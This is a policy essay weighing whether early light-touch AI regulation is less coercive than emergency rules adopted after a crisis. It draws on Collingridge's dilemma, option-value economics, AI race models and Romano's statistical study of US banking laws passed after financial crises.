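# Whether AI safeguards adopted before crises are less coercive than emergency measures adopted afterward

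## The claim, its parts and the people who dispute it

People in AI policy continue to disagree about whether governments should regulate AI before it causes a disaster or afterward. One side argues that modest safeguards now would be less coercive, because legislators who act after a disaster act hastily and go too far. A safeguard here means any measure meant to reduce a technology's dangers, from a company's own promise to a statute. The other side replies that nobody yet understands AI's dangers well enough to write good rules, and that bad rules tend to stay in place.

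Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, made the usual argument for acting early in June 2024. She told an audience in Washington that Congress was "not super good at passing laws, unless there's a massive crisis". According to TechCrunch's *Helen Toner worries 'not super functional' Congress will flub AI policy* (2024), she said that the more thoughtful people in the field wanted "light-touch" guardrails at once, which would make later crises less severe and a hurried, badly considered response less likely.

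### Three claims in one

That argument packs together three claims, and each could be true while the others are false:

1. Crises produce harsher rules than calm deliberation about the same danger would.
2. Early safeguards prevent those crises, or soften the rules that follow them.
3. The errors in early rules cost less than the harshness they avert.

The rest of the claim does not follow from its first part, because a legislature might overreact to a disaster just as badly with an early law on the books as without one. It might even overreact more, since legislators can give new powers to an agency that already exists. Dean Ball, the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, raised a related worry in December 2025 on the podcast of the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours. Ball expects teachers' unions, actors and therapists to fight AI that threatens their jobs, and fears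 that they would use a regulator built for catastrophic risks to do so.

A little notation makes the dependence plain. Let $p_0$ be the chance of a crisis without early safeguards, and $H_0$ the burden of the rules that would follow it. Let $p_1$ and $H_1$ be the same quantities with early safeguards in place, and let $E$ be the burden of the early rules themselves, mistakes included. Acting early is less coercive overall only if

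$$E < p_0H_0 - p_1H_1.$$

In a hypothetical example, there is a 50% chance of a crisis without early safeguards, and the crisis would bring rules with a burden of 10. Early safeguards cut the chance to 40% and the burden to 8. They therefore reduce the expected burden of crisis rules from 5 to 3.2, a difference of 1.8. If the early safeguards themselves impose a burden of 2, they increase the total expected burden, even though crises do bring harsh rules and early safeguards do soften them.

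The inequality leaves out the damage the crisis itself does. A safeguard that prevents a pandemic is worth having whether or not it also prevents a harsh law. The argument from coercion matters mostly to people who dislike regulation, because it gives them a reason to accept some of it now.

### What counts as coercive

Treating the burden as one number is also a simplification. Coercion, meaning how far a measure forces people's hand, has at least six components.

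| Measure | Question | Mild end | Severe end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bindingness | Can a firm refuse? | A promise the firm may withdraw | An order with the force of law |
| Breadth | Which firms, products and users does it reach? | One product | A whole industry and its customers |
| Penalties | What does a breach cost? | Bad publicity | Loss of the business |
| Notice | How long before it takes effect? | Years | Days or hours |
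| Official discretion | Can a firm tell in advance what it must do? | Published criteria | Case-by-case decisions |
| Duration | When does it end? | On a set date | Only if someone repeals it |

The components can occur separately, as they did in June 2026. On June 2 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary process for developers to share new models with the government before release. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) highlighted a clause stating that nothing in the order authorized "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". Less than two weeks later, as Lawfare recounts, the administration changed course. According to Ball's *Leviathan Waking* (2026), officials learned of a jailbreak, a way around some of the safeguards on Anthropic's new model Fable, and demanded that the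 company withdraw the model. When Anthropic did not, the government imposed export controls that barred everyone but US persons from Fable and from Mythos, the more powerful model behind it.

The measure formally covered only two models from one company, but Anthropic could not check who was a US person and had to pull them for every user in the world. It came with only days of notice. Officials had almost total discretion, and Ball complained that there was no text to analyze. The controls were brief, and the Commerce Department lifted them on June 30, but some of the coercion outlasted them. AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* reports that before they were lifted, Anthropic agreed to work with the government on protocols for future models.

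A rule's severity at its peak is different from its total burden over time. Shutting down a product worldwide for a few weeks is about as severe as regulation gets. A permanent duty to test every new model might delay each release by only a month, but for a company that releases three models a year, those delays would add up to thirty months over a decade. Comparing a mild early rule with a harsh late one only by peak severity therefore understates the early rule's burden.

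The word "safeguard" also covers measures of very different force. A voluntary commitment binds a company only as long as the company wishes. For example, in its Responsible Scaling Policy, in place since September 2023, Anthropic promises stricter security once its models pass stated capability thresholds. A light-touch rule is binding but demands little, such as disclosure or incident reporting, and leaves methods to the company. A binding standard specifies what a developer must do or prove, as American drug law does before a medicine can be sold. An emergency measure is a restriction that a government imposes during or soon after a crisis, through a shortened procedure or under emergency powers. Official labels do not reliably show which kind a measure is. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), Ball argued that the "voluntary" testing program of June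 was actually compulsory licensing, with requirements that nobody, including the administration, knew.

### The case for acting early

Anthropic made the fullest corporate version of the argument in October 2024 in *The case for targeted regulation*, which urged governments to act within eighteen months and warned that delay could bring "poorly-designed, knee-jerk regulation" that slowed progress without preventing harm. Its main reason was how fast AI was improving. The best score it listed on SWE-bench, a test built from real programming problems, had risen from 1.96% to 49% in a year. It proposed a modest law that would require companies to publish their safety policies and the results of their risk evaluations, and would provide some way to check that these were accurate. Company policies would serve as the prototype, so that firms could find out what was workable before legislators wrote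 it into law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in a June 2026 essay, which he published with a legislative proposal on testing frontier models (those at or near the highest level of general capability).

The eighteen months in Anthropic's October 2024 warning ended in April 2026. At about that time, Just Security counted only two American jurisdictions with enforceable obligations on frontier developers: California, whose SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York, whose RAISE Act does not take effect until January 2027. The export controls came two months after the eighteen-month period ended. This sequence fits the warning well, though Anthropic is an interested party because it sells the models and wrote the policy it offers as a template.

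One reason to expect an early rule to be less coercive is that it gives officials options between doing nothing and shutting a product down. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* makes this point about a White House intervention over Mythos. The White House had no specific authority to block a model and no thresholds for deciding when to do so, and its only leverage was the threat of a worse relationship with the company. The article concludes that this kind of improvisation "is what happens in the absence of actual regulation".

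Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser, who study technology governance at Oxford and Munich, defend early rules on different grounds. In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (February 2026), they compare waiting to letting pollution run its course before anyone cleans it up. They argue that inaction is itself a decision, because the technology keeps shaping society in the meantime. They accept that early regulators can misjudge risks, as when the authorities in the first days of steam trains feared that passengers would suffocate above 20 miles an hour and neglected the boilers, which exploded. But they argue that legislators do not have to get regulation right on the first attempt, because they can revise rules as they learn. They also concede that agreement is hard to win, institutions prefer stability, and rules are more likely to persist than to change. If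 so, their case depends on building revision into the rules from the start.

### The case for waiting

John Cochrane, an economist at the Hoover Institution, draws the opposite conclusion from the same ignorance. Sooran's *Cochrane's Law* reproduces long passages of an essay Cochrane wrote for *The Digitalist Papers*, a collection on AI and democracy. In the essay, Cochrane argues that nobody has ever foreseen the social consequences of a major technology. He says that regulation of looms, cars and aircraft followed experience, and that a safety regulator in 1910 could not have written the rules for the Boeing 737 without killing air travel. He blames fear for Europe's near-ban on genetically modified crops and for the stifling of nuclear power. He also argues that regulation tends to end up serving the firms it governs, which use it to keep out competitors. In *AI*, a 2026 Cato Institute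 podcast episode, Cochrane added that a regulator with the power to approve chatbots before release would use it to censor them.

This case rests mainly on the historical claim that "there has always been time to learn". Cochrane's essay contains a counterexample. Cochrane writes that a human-engineered virus almost certainly caused the Covid-19 pandemic, and that the thing that needed regulating was research to make viruses more dangerous. The virus's origin is disputed, but in Cochrane's account people learned this lesson after the pandemic.

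A narrower version of the argument concerns the burden of proof. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *We need to avoid a ‘ready, fire, aim!’ approach to AI regulation*, a 2023 opinion piece, asks for proof of an actual market failure before any new rule. It doubts that 435 existing federal agencies lack the authority to deal with whatever comes up, and it assumes that people will know more about safeguards by the time existential threats become pressing. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) counters that governments neglect real risks when the bar for evidence is too high, as they did with tobacco and fossil fuels. Knowledge about safeguards will also arrive in time only if somebody produces it, and a disclosure rule is one way to get it.

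Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that lawmakers can act in haste even without a crisis. In Dickinson's account, people greet a new technology with wonder, then fear it, then legislate, as they did with the printing press, comic books, radio and video games, which caused alarm but hardly a disaster. If so, a rule adopted before any disaster may still be a product of panic. Dickinson adds that early statutes can lock in early designs and favor large firms. When Mississippi required social media platforms to verify ages, the small platform Bluesky left the state. Dickinson would rather leave AI to the general law of fraud, contract and injury that courts already apply.

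Ball makes the most detailed argument about timing itself. In 2024 California's legislature was considering SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from frontier models that the governor later vetoed. Ball argued in *The Timing of AI Regulation* that waiting is dangerous only if three things happen together: models leap from harmless to catastrophic, they are out of anyone's control when they do, and governments sit idle through the six to eighteen months in which this happens. Ball found the leap believable but thought loss of control unlikely, because developers of closed models can monitor their users and developers of open ones would have to be fanatics to release something so dangerous. Ball thought government inaction was the least likely of the three, citing the pandemic as evidence that when the federal government feels threatened, "it tends to lash out aggressively".

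Ball offers that last step as reassurance that there will be time to act, but it is also the premise of Toner's warning. Two years later, Ball said the United States had swung within weeks from a system "implausibly laissez-faire" for the risks involved to one that nearly every expert found incomprehensibly strict.

Ball's deeper objection is to lock-in, the persistence of a rule after its reasons have failed. A future model might remember more simply by reading longer inputs, Ball told 80,000 Hours, or it might rewrite itself as it learns, and the two would need quite different governance. Where the threat is already well defined, as with quantum computers that could break today's encryption, Ball favors preparing early. Ball also came round to SB 53, the milder successor to SB 1047, after OpenAI's first reasoning model made the risks look closer. Small steps now are fine, on this view,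 and large ones are not. That puts Ball nearer to Toner than the rhetoric of the two camps suggests. Their real disagreement is over binding standards, and over whether a small rule stays small. (The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* records that Ball has since gone to work on policy for that company.)

Behind both camps lies the Collingridge dilemma, the observation that a technology is easiest to control when its effects are least known.

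### The view that only crises bring serious rules

Some observers think there is little chance of adopting safeguards before a crisis. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress toward global rules may become politically feasible only through a crisis, because a crisis shortens the time for decisions and weakens the players who could otherwise block them. The 1986 Chernobyl disaster led to binding conventions on nuclear safety that Cold War tensions had held up, and the 2008 crash led to stronger capital requirements for banks. The legal scholar John Coffee makes a similar argument about financial reform. Gardels's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition* reports a bleaker view from inside the industry. It quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on a conversation with the head of an AI company, who regarded a Chernobyl-scale disaster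 as "the best-case scenario" because the executive saw the alternative as no intervention until something larger and perhaps irreversible happened.

If this is right, comparing mild early rules with harsh late ones is beside the point, since the choice is between late rules and none. The claim looks too strong for domestic law, since California and New York both legislated without an AI catastrophe. It is more plausible for treaties, but even there a crisis does not guarantee a useful response. Leicht, in *Against Wake-Up Calls*, points to the Maginot Line, which France built with the last war in mind and which German forces went around in 1940. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* objects to hoping for small disasters at all and insists that regulation "cannot be written in blood alone". Even Chatham House, which expects crises to drive political action, accepts that not every crisis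 changes governance and recommends that companies and governments set up channels for sharing information beforehand.

### Why the question is hard to test

If early safeguards work perfectly, there is no crisis and no harsh law afterward, so an observer sees only a rule and an uneventful industry. A useless rule could look the same. Ball told 80,000 Hours in December 2025 that there had been no catastrophic incident that SB 1047 would have averted. That was a fair point against people who had called the bill urgent. But the bill was aimed at rare events, so a quiet year or so was likely whether or not the bill was wise. If it had become law, its supporters could have credited it for the same lack of incidents.

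The costs of rules are just as easy to miss. In the 1960s the drug thalidomide caused severe birth defects, and American law afterward required proof that new medicines were safe and effective. *On using crises to shift political will for AI* argues that these requirements slow drug development far more than is needed to prevent another thalidomide disaster. It says they survive because the public felt the scandal but doesn't notice when medicines arrive late.

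Selection bias further weakens the comparison between early safeguards and emergency laws. A field may get early rules because its practitioners are few, agree about the danger and have little money at stake. Such a field might have avoided harsh legislation even without those rules, so its calm history is weak evidence that they helped. The crises people remember are also mostly the ones that produced laws. And a severe law passed after a severe disaster may be proportionate to the danger. Showing that it was an overreaction requires knowing what a calm legislature would have done with the same information.

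The June 2026 controls show that a single case can support conflicting interpretations. SB 53 had been in force for five months, so one could argue that a light-touch law failed to prevent an emergency measure. But one could also argue that a state law gave federal officials no procedure to follow, and that what mattered was the lack of an early federal rule. Better evidence would come from comparing places that faced the same danger with different rules already in force, or from following one field through several crises and recording which controls officials later removed.

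## Models of when to act under uncertainty

The choice between acting early with little knowledge and acting late with more is much older than AI. Philosophers, economists and game theorists have modelled it, and their models help separate the disagreements that evidence could settle from those that depend on guesses.

### Collingridge's dilemma and his remedy

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described a dilemma about controlling technology in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's harmful effects, he argued, people have to know that it has or will have them and be able to change it, but often they can't do both at once. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to justify changing it. By the time the effects are plain, control has become "costly and slow". His example was the car. *Collingridge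 and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) discusses this example at length. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Today the damage is obvious, but so many other things depend on the car that changing it means changing them too, a condition Collingridge called entrenchment.

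Both sides of the AI debate can use the dilemma. Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, cite it to defend the EU's AI Act, which they see as early enough to prevent harm and flexible enough to adjust. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, gives an example of error in each direction. The United States fell behind in stem-cell research after a 2001 moratorium, and governments left social media alone for two decades and are still struggling with the results.

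The Collingridge dilemma gives less support than it seems to for the claim that early safeguards are less coercive. Collingridge expected late control to be slow, whereas people who warn about emergency measures expect it to be too fast. Both could be true of AI. Officials can cut off a new model within days, as they did in June 2026, but they could not easily remove one that hospitals and banks rely on. The closest the dilemma comes to predicting harsher rules is its suggestion that changing an entrenched technology may take more force.

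Collingridge also proposed a remedy, though Genus and Stirling found in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that writers on responsible innovation often cite the dilemma without engaging much with the rest of his work. Collingridge thought that early prediction was hopeless, so he saw no point in calculating the expected results of each option and instead advised people to make decisions that are easy to correct. Mistakes in such decisions are quick and cheap to discover, do little damage, and cost little to undo. If nobody can tell in advance what undoing a decision would cost, he preferred the option with low fixed costs, because less is lost if it fails.

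A regulation is also a decision made under uncertainty, so the same test applies to it. A duty to report incidents does well because, if it turns out to be pointless, legislators can drop it and companies have wasted only some staff time. A licensing system does worse because it creates an agency, a compliance industry and a group of licensed firms that benefit from keeping rivals out, all of which would resist repeal.

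Croy objects that correctability costs money, as Collingridge admitted, and that nobody can decide how much of it to buy without some ability to predict. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring it either. The money would also be wasted if the mistakes turned out to be trivial or rare. Collingridge answered that people can judge how flexible a system is from the system itself, without knowing what problems it will face. But they would still have to decide whether a more flexible option is worth the money. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, add that his criteria, taken seriously, could put an end to new technologies altogether.

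In practice, people usually know something about a new technology's risks. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews about forty years of experience and concludes that the tension is real but manageable. New technologies often have familiar risks. A new factory process, for example, may emit a pollutant that chemists already understand. Nuclear power, Collingridge's worst case, has a good safety record in the article's account, partly because a few competent organizations run the plants and engineers built in several layers of protection. The article finds control hardest where the mechanism of harm is new, where the risk depends on how people respond to the technology, or where the capability is diffuse and poorly defined. All three conditions arguably apply to frontier AI.

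The same article describes how environmental rules usually lag behind and then catch up. For example, Americans put millions of polluting cars on the road before anyone began cleaning them up. According to the article, this is a success only if nothing in nature collapses suddenly or permanently in the meantime. Economists have a way to analyze that condition.

### The value of keeping a choice open

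Two papers from 1974 examined how irreversibility should affect decisions under uncertainty. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. Planners could always cut the forest down later, but could not restore it afterward. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often, even if they don't mind risk, because the averages leave out the benefit of learning more before deciding. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental preservation, uncertainty, and irreversibility*, likewise argued for more caution about activities that do irreversible environmental harm. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open "option value".

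The idea soon spread to business investment. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke 1980) gave a simple rule: investors should commit to a project only when the cost of deferring it exceeds the expected value of the information they would gain by waiting. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck 1990) summarized the theory, and Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck published a book on it in 1994.

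The difficulty of repealing a law can be a reason to regulate later, but the harm it would prevent may also be hard to undo. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, points out that the two irreversibilities "work in opposite directions". A power company that installs equipment to clean its smoke cannot get the money back if the smoke turns out to be harmless, which favors waiting. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for many years whatever anyone decides later, which favors acting.

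Pindyck's basic model shows how large the first effect can be. Society chooses one moment at which to stop emitting a pollutant, at a cost it can never recover. Meanwhile the damage that each unit of pollution does drifts up and down at random. Suppose ordinary cost-benefit analysis would recommend acting once damage reaches a level $\theta_0$. The best policy is to wait until it reaches

$$\theta^* = \frac{\gamma}{\gamma - 1}\,\theta_0,$$

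where $\gamma$ is a number above 1 that falls as uncertainty rises. With a discount rate of 4%, no trend in the damage and a volatility of 20% a year, $\gamma$ is 2, so society should wait until the damage is twice as bad as cost-benefit analysis would require. With a volatility of 40% it should wait until the damage is about 3.7 times as bad.

Those multiples depend on the whole cost of the policy being sunk. Pindyck describes an earlier model by the economist Charles Kolstad in which no cost is sunk, and the prospect of faster learning is then a reason to pollute less at the start. When part of the cost is sunk, the effect could go either way. So there is no general economic case for or against waiting, and much depends on how easily a government can reverse a rule. Sims notes in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty* that sunk costs and political inflexibility often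 outweigh the irreversibility of environmental damage. Political inflexibility is much the same as lock-in, so this lends some support to Ball's worry about early AI laws. The support is weaker if the danger could arrive suddenly, because the pollutant in Pindyck's basic model builds up gradually and regulators can watch it.

A decision about when to act should depend on how much would be lost and how much it would cost to recover, not simply on whether the loss is irreversible. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Sunstein (2008) observes that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs only one way. If a government delays an oil project by five years, nobody gets those five years of oil back. Sunstein also warns in the earlier *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) that sometimes every option carries a risk of irreversible harm.

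Sunstein still thinks some precautions are worth buying as options. Regulators pay a modest sum now to be able to prevent a large loss later, and they never use the option if the danger turns out to be small. Sunstein calls this approach "act, then learn". An incident-reporting law fits the description well because it costs little and leaves the government with data and staff who understand it. It also speeds up learning, whereas in Pindyck's model information arrives at the same rate whether or not society acts.

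### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how these considerations combine. Without early action, a crisis has a probability of 0.3 and brings a government response with a burden of 100, so the expected burden is 30. An early rule costs 5. It cuts the probability of a crisis to 0.2 and the burden of the response to 60, for an expected 12. There is also a 0.4 chance that the rule is a mistake, in which case it stays on the books anyway and imposes a lock-in cost $L$. The total is

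$$5 + 0.2 \times 60 + 0.4L = 17 + 0.4L.$$

If $L$ is 20, the total is 25 and the early rule is less coercive. If $L$ is 40, the total is 33 and waiting for the crisis is less coercive. The two choices are equally coercive when $L$ is 32.5.

The result also depends on whether the early rule achieves both of its purposes, only one or neither. The table shows the total burden in each case, which must be below 30 for the early rule to be the less burdensome option.

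| Effect of the early rule | Total if $L$ = 20 | Total if $L$ = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Makes a crisis less likely and softens the response | 25 | 33 |
| Only makes a crisis less likely | 33 | 41 |
| Only softens the response | 31 | 39 |
| Neither | 43 | 51 |

Even with the smaller harm from lock-in, the rule is worth its burden only if it has both effects. Evidence that safeguards prevent accidents is therefore not enough to show that they reduce coercion overall.

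With $L$ at 20, the chance that the rule is a mistake could rise from 0.4 to 0.65 before the advantage disappeared. But if the chance of a crisis without the rule were 0.25 instead of 0.3, the advantage would be gone. The burden of 100 also rests on the assumption that frightened legislatures overreact.

Legislators have more control over $L$ than over most other inputs. To put Collingridge's remedy in numbers, suppose a mistaken rule causes a loss of 4 for each year it lasts. Then $L$ is 20 if legislators repeal it after five years and 40 if they take ten, and adopting the rule early is worthwhile only if they can repeal a mistaken one within about eight years. A sunset clause, which ends a rule on a set date unless legislators renew it, could limit the period to five years, though it may also end a good rule.

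Waiting for information could be better than either adopting the rule at once or having no early rule. Suppose a year of study would reveal for certain whether the rule is a mistake. Legislators would then adopt it only if it was sound, and the expected burden would be $0.6 \times 17 + 0.4 \times 30 = 22.2$, before counting the extra risk during that year. If $L$ is 20, that is 2.8 less than the expected burden of adopting the rule at once. If $L$ is 40, it is 7.8 less than the expected burden of having no early rule. Waiting is the best choice if the year's extra risk adds less than this difference to the expected burden.

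Counting the damage from the crisis would strengthen the case for the early rule. If each crisis caused damage of 100 on the same scale, the rule would prevent another 10 and would be worth having even if the harm from lock-in were 57.5. People may disagree about early rules because they differ over whether to count that damage.

### Racing toward a goal

A company's incentive to be careful depends partly on what its rivals do. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, modelled AI development as a race with a fixed number of rounds. In each round, a developer works either safely or unsafely. Safe work costs extra. Unsafe work is $s$ times as fast, but a developer who always works unsafely has a probability $p_r$ of a disaster that wipes out its gains. Developers earn a small benefit each round, and the first to finish wins a large prize. If inspectors catch a developer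 working unsafely, it loses that round's benefit. Over time, developers copy whichever strategy earns the most.

When the goal is near, the prize dwarfs everything else. If both developers in a two-way race are unsafe, they finish $s$ times as fast as two safe ones would, but each keeps its share only with probability $1 - p_r$. Both therefore do better by being safe when $(1 - p_r)s$ is less than 1, or

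$$p_r > 1 - \frac{1}{s}.$$

Developers may still choose unsafe work, because an unsafe developer who races a safe one takes the whole prize. For a developer who meets safe and unsafe rivals equally often, unsafe work pays $3s$ times as much as safe work, ignoring the risk of disaster. Competition therefore favors unsafe work until $p_r$ exceeds $1 - 1/(3s)$.

If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work, the two risk thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Developers choose safety without any rule when the risk is above 0.78. Below 0.33, they are better off taking the risk, and a safety rule only slows them down. Regulation helps between the thresholds, in what Han and colleagues call the dilemma zone, where everyone would gain from safety but competition pushes them away from it. The zone grows as more developers join the race.

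When the goal is far away, the steady benefits of each round matter more than the prize, so developers mostly act safely by choice. If the risk is also low, they may even be too cautious, and Han and colleagues find that less monitoring would then make developers better off. A safety rule that is right for a short race can therefore be wrong for a long one. Some of the argument about when to regulate AI is about how near the goal is. Ball, for example, changed his mind about California's law after reasoning models made the risks look closer.

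The thresholds are a poor guide to policy because Han and colleagues measure welfare by the average payoff of the developers in the race. A one-in-three chance of disaster may be tolerable for a company that risks only its own investment, but not for a public that would also be harmed. If outsiders bear much of the harm, safety rules are justified at much lower risks. The model also leaves out legislatures that might overreact to a disaster and companies that behave well because they fear a law.

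Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, extended the model to private regulators whom the government licenses and pays. They found that regulation goes too far when the risk is low and cutting corners saves a lot of time, and they note that the level of risk and the time saved are two of the most uncertain quantities in the model. Small differences in how regulators are paid also mattered a great deal. If the government pays them only for the violations they catch, the scheme tends to fail. Companies behave well when a regulator is vigilant, so the regulator catches nobody, earns nothing and has no reason to keep investing. It works better to pay regulators unless they miss something they should have caught. A legislature could easily pick the wrong version, which is one reason to take seriously the chance of error in an early rule.

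### When delay weakens the case for acting

Most of these models treat waiting as a way to make a better decision later. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, argue that the later decision may come too late to be useful. They treat AI as a complex system, whose many parts interact so that a small fault can spread widely. They compare this to a pandemic, in which border closures and stay-at-home orders do the most good before the disease has spread, when officials know least about it. Once it is everywhere, officials know far more, but the same measures achieve less and are harder to justify.

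This argument supports acting early, but it doesn't suggest that early rules would be mild, since a lockdown is among the most coercive things a government can do. Governments may also impose strong measures even after those measures have stopped working, which would bring the coercion without the benefit. The argument also rests on an analogy. Kolt and colleagues do not estimate how soon an AI failure would become impossible to contain, and the answer surely differs between a flaw in a model that one company hosts and a flaw in one that thousands of people have already downloaded.

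Kolt and colleagues pair early action with rules that adapt, but their examples show how hard it is to write rules that are neither too rigid nor too easy to change. The EU's AI Act is difficult to amend as a whole, although officials can change some parts through secondary rules. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was easy to reverse, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Kolt and colleagues also observe that the main frameworks do not specify what information would lead to a change. It is unclear, for instance, what evidence the EU would need to take an application off its list of high-risk uses. They defend some of this vagueness because nobody can write a rule for every contingency. But a rule that officials may revise is correctable in Collingridge's sense only if somebody notices the mistake and has a reason to act on it.

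### Where the numbers would have to come from

The models agree fairly well on which factors matter. An early rule looks better if the harm is permanent, if the rule is easy to withdraw, if it produces information and if the danger is near. It looks worse if useful knowledge will soon arrive anyway or if mistaken rules tend to last.

The models don't supply their own input values, so a modeller can favour either acting early or waiting by choosing them. Nobody has measured the lock-in cost of an AI law, and the 0.4 chance of error in the example could as easily have been 0.1 or 0.7. Collingridge's partial answer, as Genus and Stirling explain it, was that people could avoid big mistakes with a new technology by learning from similar decisions, even before they understood the technology. Other fields have had both early rules and crises, so researchers can check how long mistaken rules lasted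 and whether governments that already had rules responded less harshly to crises.

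## Statistical studies of laws passed after crises

The case for acting early starts from the claim that crises produce harsher rules than calm deliberation would. Scholars have proposed several reasons this might happen, and a few have compared laws passed after crises with laws passed at other times. These comparisons mostly support the claim, at least for American banking, but are weak evidence about whether early rules would have helped.

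### Why a crisis might lead to harsh rules

Legislators can deal with only a few problems at once. The political scientist John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that a disaster, which he called a focusing event, can move a neglected problem to the top of the list. Such an event leads to a law only if somebody has a proposal ready and the political mood is favorable, and the opportunity soon passes. Thomas Birkland compared hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in *After Disaster* (1997) and found that their effects on Congress differed considerably. An organized community of scientists and engineers pressed for new policies after each earthquake, but no comparable group existed for hurricanes.

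Focusing events explain why laws follow disasters. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein offered a reason those laws might be too strict. People judge how likely a danger is partly by how easily they can think of examples. Each news report makes the danger easier to recall, so more people worry and talk about it, which leads to more reports. People who doubt the danger may keep quiet to avoid seeming callous. One of their examples was Love Canal, a neighborhood in New York State beside a buried chemical dump. Alarm about it helped bring about the 1980 Superfund law on cleaning up toxic waste, although Kuran and Sunstein thought the evidence of harm to residents was weak.

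In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs argued that American government grew in bursts during the two world wars and the Great Depression, and then shrank only part of the way back. Some agencies and laws survived, and people who had got used to a larger government objected to it less. Higgs called this a ratchet. For example, Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in 1917 for use against Germany, and President Franklin Roosevelt relied on it in 1933, in peacetime, to close every bank in the country.

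If Kingdon is right, legislators in a crisis take up whatever proposal is ready, so a modest scheme drafted beforehand might displace a harsher one. Trusted data on incidents might slow a cascade, although a regulator could also add to the alarm. Higgs's ratchet is more a reason for caution about early rules, because officials can use an old power in the next emergency for a purpose its drafters never intended.

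### Romano's test on American banking laws

Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, tested a version of the ratchet in *Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?* (2024). Her proposed "iron law" is that Congress always responds to a financial crisis with laws that increase regulation. Legislators who want to be reelected feel they must act, even though nobody yet knows what went wrong. The laws are then hard to repeal because a repeal has to pass the same committees and votes as a new law, Congress has little time for matters it considers settled, and firms that have paid to comply lose interest in changing the rules. Lloyd Blankfein, then head of Goldman Sachs, said that burdensome regulation acts as "a bit of a moat around our business". These obstacles would also protect a mistaken rule that legislators passed early.

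Economists count three American banking crises since the founding of the Federal Reserve: the Great Depression (1929–33), the savings-and-loan crisis (1984–91) and the global financial crisis (2007–10). Romano took a list of important banking laws from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, and kept the 25 that dealt specifically with banking regulation, dating from 1927 to 2010. Romano called a law crisis-driven if Congress passed it during a crisis or within two years of its end. Ten of the 25 laws met this definition.

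Romano first checked whether the laws came at random times. A runs test compares the sequence of years with and without new laws to a series of coin flips. The crisis-driven laws came in clusters that chance would almost never produce (z = −4.06), while the timing of the other laws looked random (z = 0.65). But Romano defines crisis-driven laws by their dates, so they would cluster in crisis years even if Congress ignored crises.

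A fairer test is to pool all 25 laws and check whether Congress was more likely to pass one in a crisis period. By Romano's dates, Congress passed at least one important banking law in 10 of the 21 crisis-period years between 1927 and 2010 (48%), and in 12 of the other 63 years (19%). If crises made no difference, a gap that large would appear only about 1% of the time.

Romano measured how strict the laws were by counting the words "shall", "must", "may not", "prohibited" and "required". These usually impose a duty or a ban, so their number is a rough guide to how much a law restricts firms. Romano measured complexity by counting words such as "if", "except" and "unless", which make the reader work out which case applies. The idea comes from software engineering, where each "if" in a program creates another path that the program might take. A third measure, which Romano could calculate for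 only twenty laws, estimates how much discretion a law gives to agencies after allowing for the limits it sets on them. Romano then counted the same words in the federal banking regulations that agencies issued after each law.

| Average | Crisis-driven laws | Other laws |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictive words in the law | 1,220 | 339 |
| Conditional words in the law | 612 | 218 |
| Discretion given to agencies (maximum 1) | 0.34 | 0.18 |
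| Growth of restrictive words in regulations within one year | 17.3% | 2.6% |
| Growth of restrictive words in regulations within two years | 25.5% | 10.3% |
| Growth of conditional words in regulations within two years | 26.3% | 5.2% |

The crisis-driven laws contained nearly four times as many restrictive words as the fifteen other laws, and almost three times as many conditional ones. The difference remained when Romano controlled for the year of each law, so it isn't explained by Congress becoming wordier over time. However, the counts are totals, so a long law scores higher than a short one even if it is no stricter on any single point. With only ten crisis-driven laws, one very long law, such as the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 at more than 800 pages, can raise the average a great deal. The other laws also include several that Congress passed partly to loosen regulation, such as those of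 1994, 1996 and 1999. The gap therefore reflects differences in Congress's aims as well as any tendency to overregulate after crises.

Official discretion is one component of coercion, and the crisis-driven laws scored almost twice as high on it, but the difference was not statistically significant. Romano had considered a more charitable possibility, that legislators who know they are acting in ignorance leave the details for experts to settle later. The data are too limited to show whether they do.

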